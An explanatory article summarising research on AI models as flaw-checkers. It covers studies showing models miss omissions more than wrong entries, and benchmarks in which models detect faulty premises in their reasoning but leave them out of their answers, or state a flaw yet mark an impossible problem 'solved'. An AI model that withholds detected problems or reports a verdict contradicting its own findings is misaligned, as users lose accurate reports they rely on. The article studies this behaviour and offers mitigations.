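Asking a model to check for flaws may not help much if the flaw is that something is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) compared how well models find wrong entries in a list with how well they find missing ones. The models saw a proposed answer key for each of 240 word meanings from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. Some keys matched WordNet exactly, some had two wrong words added, and some lacked two of the right words. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

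| Reviewer | Wrong entries caught (%) | Missing entries restored (%) | Unneeded removals per correct key | Unneeded additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0 | 37.5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more missing words, but it also added about five times as many unneeded words to correct keys, so some of its success probably came from guessing more. A few of those additions may have been right, since WordNet lacks some real synonyms.

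To remove that doubt, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 lists of 15 words with a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed selection of the words that satisfy it. GPT-5.1 removed 94% of the wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed something from 64% of the correct selections and added something to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance. This subtraction may understate how well GPT-5.1 finds omissions, because any addition to a correct selection counts as a false alarm, while a success requires adding the particular word that is missing.

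Omissions from a list are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong entries. If a list of words for "unwilling to spend money" includes "generous", anyone who reads it can object, but to notice that "miserly" is missing, the reviewer has to think of that word first. Even a reviewer who judges every word perfectly can't be sure that an open-ended list is complete, because it may lack a word they never considered. Several rounds of review can therefore remove most of the wrong entries and still leave the gaps.

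Working through the candidates one at a time can help. Models did not use extended reasoning in the main experiments, but when GPT-5.1 reasoned before selecting the qualifying words itself, its F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about as high as when it judged words individually. This was possible because the task had a clear rule. When models wrote tests for programs, with no simple rule for what the tests should contain, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

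### From word lists to arguments

A missing case in a proof may pose the same difficulty, though this is an inference, because Chen and colleagues didn't test proofs. Suppose a proof is meant to show that every square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, but it covers only the squares of numbers of the form 3k and 3k + 1, leaving out 3k + 2. Every calculation in it is correct, so a checker that only tests each line will find nothing wrong. To detect the omission, the checker also has to work out which cases the proof needs.

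There are only three possible remainders, so a checker that looks for a missing case can go through them all. There is rarely such a list for empirical arguments. If a study finds that pupils in small classes get better marks and concludes that small classes improve learning, a reader has to think of the possibility that richer schools have smaller classes. Ruling that out still leaves alternatives that nobody has thought of. Omissions may therefore be even harder to find in empirical arguments than in proofs.

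Some earlier results fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 accepted university-level proofs with structural gaps, and Litvak made his planted errors harder to find by deleting material from papers. But neither result compares omissions with errors of equal difficulty, so the size of the effect in real arguments is unknown.

A user can check for some omissions by asking the model to list what an argument should cover and then comparing the argument with the list. For a proof, the user can ask for every case and every condition of each cited theorem, along with the line that deals with each. For an empirical argument, the user can ask which other explanations would produce the same data and which of them the author has ruled out. It may help to request the list before showing the model the argument, so that the author's choices don't limit it. Without such a list, a no-flaw report is best read as a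 judgment only of what the text contains.

### Noticed in the reasoning, missing from the answer

The reasoning that some models write before an answer can show that they detected a flaw they didn't report. In a PCBench problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which would be 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went over the contradiction repeatedly and then discarded the quarter. Its answer used the 182 yards without mentioning the conflict.

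*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how often this happens when people ask for recommendations. The benchmark contains 4,623 flawed requests about films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. The model receives a customer's history, information about the available items and the request, but no instruction to look for problems. In one example, a customer wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't record type size.

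On average, the 11 models mentioned the fault in 51.5% of their answers. Across 400 matched pairs of requests, they flagged 49.5% of the flawed ones and 0.55% of the sound ones. Sound requests were therefore only about twice as likely as flawed ones to get an answer without criticism.

The researchers could also examine the reasoning of seven of the models, and had three language models judge it separately from the answer. Among responses where the model detected a faulty premise in its reasoning, 26.9% didn't mention it in the answer. The share ranged from 19.9% for GPT-5.5 to 30.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published rates imply that in about half of all the answers that didn't mention the fault, the model had detected it in its reasoning.

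The type of fault made a larger difference than the model. The middle column of this table follows from the published counts.

| Fault in the request | Detected in the reasoning (%) | Detected but left out of the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks information needed to choose | 41 | 73 |
| Contradicts itself or the data | 93 | 23 |
| Is unsafe or beyond the system's powers | 88 | 19 |
| Depends on information the system doesn't have | 98 | 12 |

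Models were worst at detecting missing information, which fits the results on missing entries. Even when they detected it, their answers usually didn't mention it. In some cases this is reasonable. For example, one customer asks which of two weight benches will support him and his plates, without saying how heavy they are. The data list a limit of 600 pounds for one bench and no limit for the other. Recommending the first is sensible, but the answer still counts as a failure if it doesn't mention that the customer left out the weight. Without requests of this type, the share of withheld criticism falls from 26.9% to about 19%.

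These figures probably don't apply to proof checking. A shopping assistant is supposed to recommend something, so it may work around a doubt, whereas a proof checker is supposed to report doubts. Language models also wrote the requests, and the researchers warn that the mix of faults in them doesn't represent real customers. The researchers had reasoning text for only about three quarters of GPT-5.5's responses. Still, a model asked to find flaws may not report every flaw it notices. ProReviewer recorded some planted errors in its log but left them out of its reviews.

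A user can ask the model to end its answer by listing the assumptions it made and the objections it dismissed, with a reason for each. If the reasoning is visible, the user can also search it for doubts that the answer doesn't mention. Many of these doubts will be mistaken, so each needs checking. Cutting irrelevant background from the request may also help. When Chen, Wu and Chang removed such background from 400 requests, the models' combined score for detecting, explaining and handling faults rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

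### A stated flaw under the verdict "solved"

Sometimes a model's answer includes the criticism but its verdict contradicts it. In one of Yang and Wang's impossible problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem's gauge reading puts it 2.84 mm below its starting position. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the inconsistency, ignored the gauge, calculated the lift and marked the problem "solved".

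Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems in their first runs. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 then solved a corrected problem. A program that read only the status would miss the warning. AI raters classified these replies. Eight of the 12 involved the same kind of beam problem, so the pattern may be less common in other kinds of problems.

Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to check. The table compares the two formats in runs from the same period. Each model had 30 pairs except Sonnet 5, which had 16 because of a usage limit.

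| Model | Impossible problems rejected: "cannot solve" | "flawed" | Solvable problems solved: "cannot solve" | "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

Giving the models the option to answer "flawed" made all four reject more impossible problems, but three of them solved fewer of the solvable ones. Someone who needs both a check and a solution could ask for them separately, although Yang and Wang didn't test whether that prevents the drop in solved problems.
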